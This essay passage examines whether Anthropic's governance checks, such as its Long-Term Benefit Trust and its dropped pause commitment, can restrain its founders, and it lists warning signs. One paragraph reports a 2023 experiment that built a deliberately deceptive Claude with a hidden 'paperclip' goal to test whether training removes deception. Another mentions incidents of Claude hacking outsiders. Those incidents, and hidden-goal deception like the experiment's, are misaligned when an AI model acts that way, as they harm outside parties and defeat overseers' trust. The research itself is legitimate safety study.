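Commitments can spread between companies in the same way, and so can decisions to drop them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the end of its promise to pause by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Each company that drops a promise gives the next a stronger reason to do the same, so the belief that voluntary checks won't last can be partly self-fulfilling.

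### Whether to trust Anthropic's founders

Employees have to decide whether to trust particular people, and they often know more about those people than a regulator does. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's reasons for doubt about Anthropic include its deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of its promise to pause, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin also cites a letter to Congress that blamed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders on misconfiguration. The company later retreated from it.

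Amodei replied with his own list, which includes strict filters against biological misuse, delaying the model Mythos, the quarrel with the Pentagon, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a great deal. The choices are good evidence that its leaders will sometimes give up money for their principles. But both lists consist mostly of management decisions, and there is no sign that the trustees forced or prevented any of them. An employee could find Amodei's list convincing and still not know whether the Trust would work under a worse chief executive.

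*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is more pessimistic. It points out that Anthropic promised to pause when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped the promise when it was worth $380 billion. This doesn't prove a connection, as the essay acknowledges. The comparison is weak because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any policy change would have come at a higher valuation. The essay's better point is that the promise disappeared even though the reasoning was sound and nobody had to lie. If so, employees can't protect a commitment just by making sure honest people are in charge.

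Defenders of founder stewardship argue that sharing control among seven founders is itself a safeguard. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic describing its culture as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking", and the founders' long history together suggests they take the mission seriously.

However, people who rarely disagree may not restrain one another much. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, a syndicated column by Parmy Olson, argues that the founders are likely to follow Amodei. It reports that former employees found the company's view of existential risk hard to contradict. Olson also compares Anthropic to Meta, which used its mission of connecting people to justify changes that kept users scrolling. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used its mission this way, but a mission to act for "the benefit of humanity" could be used to justify at least as much.

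In Gioino's article, Fried raises the more basic problem that a structure has to work for decades and under leaders less agreeable than the present ones. Stewardship by trusted founders does badly on this test. The most useful question for an employee may be what would happen if the founder they trust most left.

### Does this bode ill for aligning AI systems?

Keeping a company aligned with its mission resembles aligning an AI system in two ways. The goal is hard to state precisely, and the overseers often know less than whoever or whatever they are overseeing. But these similarities may not be enough to show that people who can't do the first have little hope of doing the second.

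Good behaviour in easy conditions is also weak evidence, both for AI models and for companies' internal checks. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 Anthropic project in which the researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether standard training, based on people's ratings of the model's answers, would remove the deception. Kaplan thought it might. Hubinger replied that if they found no lasting deception, they might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Similarly, if a trust has never had to oppose its founders, outsiders can't tell whether it would.

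But the analogy is limited because the causes differ. OpenAI's board lost because staff had somewhere else to go and a great deal of money at stake, and because the directors had not won their support. These reasons have little to do with whether a training method works. Researchers can also run an experiment on a model thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a company. In other ways AI may be the harder problem, because a company consists of people who can refuse an order or testify in court, and lawmakers have centuries of experience with companies.

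The failure of a company's check should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether AI alignment is technically feasible. If a check has a 50% chance of failing when alignment is feasible and a 55% chance when it is not, its failure lowers a 50% estimate that alignment is feasible to about 48%.

Alignment research helps only if companies use it, which may mean delaying a valuable model until the tests are finished. A company that has lost the people who could insist on this may release an unsafe model even though its researchers know how to make a safer one.

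### Warning signs

Outsiders will usually have to judge a check before it fails openly. A sign is useful if it is much more common at companies whose checks are failing than at those whose checks are sound. Most of the signs below have common innocent explanations.

| Sign | Example | How much it shows alone | What would make it more serious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company amends its charter to give founders more power | Anthropic's Class F share | A lot, if the change makes the check easier to overrule | The body objected, or the company did not consult it |
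| Seats stay empty for months | The Trust's board seat, from May to at least October 2026 | Little | The vacancy decides a vote, or managers keep opposing candidates |
| The company hires a trustee | Cuéllar's move to Anthropic in August 2026 | Little | It happens repeatedly, or soon after the trustee took management's side |
| The company weakens its safety policy | Anthropic's promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Something, but less if the company explains the change | A model was about to cross the old limit |
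| The company withholds information | The unpublished Trust Agreement | Little | The company withholds it from the body itself |

Charter amendments are the easiest changes to spot, since they leave a public record, and stockholders watch for them. Legal 500 reports that a stockholder sued over Meta's new non-voting stock within a week of its announcement.

Vacancies are much harder to interpret. In August 2026 the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that the Trust was down to three trustees and that expertise in keeping AI under human control seemed less well represented than foreign policy or economics. But good trustees are hard to find, and people without that expertise can still be concerned about the risk. The economist Ben Bernanke, one of the three, had endorsed a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

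Withheld information makes all the other signs harder to interpret. Kingston first inferred that Chris Liddell was one of the Trust's appointees to the board, then decided that Daniela Amodei was more likely. Fried and Reiter also name Amodei, but loops names Liddell. Secrecy doesn't have to mean bad faith. AI Lab Watch points out that the Trust Agreement could leave the trustees powerless in practice even if its drafters did not intend to sabotage them. Even an honest company therefore has a good reason to publish such documents, since outsiders might notice a mistake that its lawyers missed.

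Anthropic showed all five signs in 2026, but that count alone doesn't show that the Trust has all but failed, because the signs may share a cause. Suppose each of the four weaker signs is 1.5 times as likely at a company whose check is failing. If the four were independent, together they would raise a 50% chance of failure to about 84%. If they all had one cause, such as a fast-growing company preparing for a stock listing, they would count as a single sign and raise it only to 60%. The right figure for these four is probably somewhere in between. The Class F share is a stronger sign than any of them.

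Some events would suggest that the checks still work. The trustees could fill the empty seat with someone who has publicly disagreed with the founders, or request an outside review of a risk report that management considers finished. Anthropic could publish the majority needed to overrule the Trust and say whether the Class F share counts towards it. Publishing these terms would do the company little harm if they are as protective as its supporters hope.
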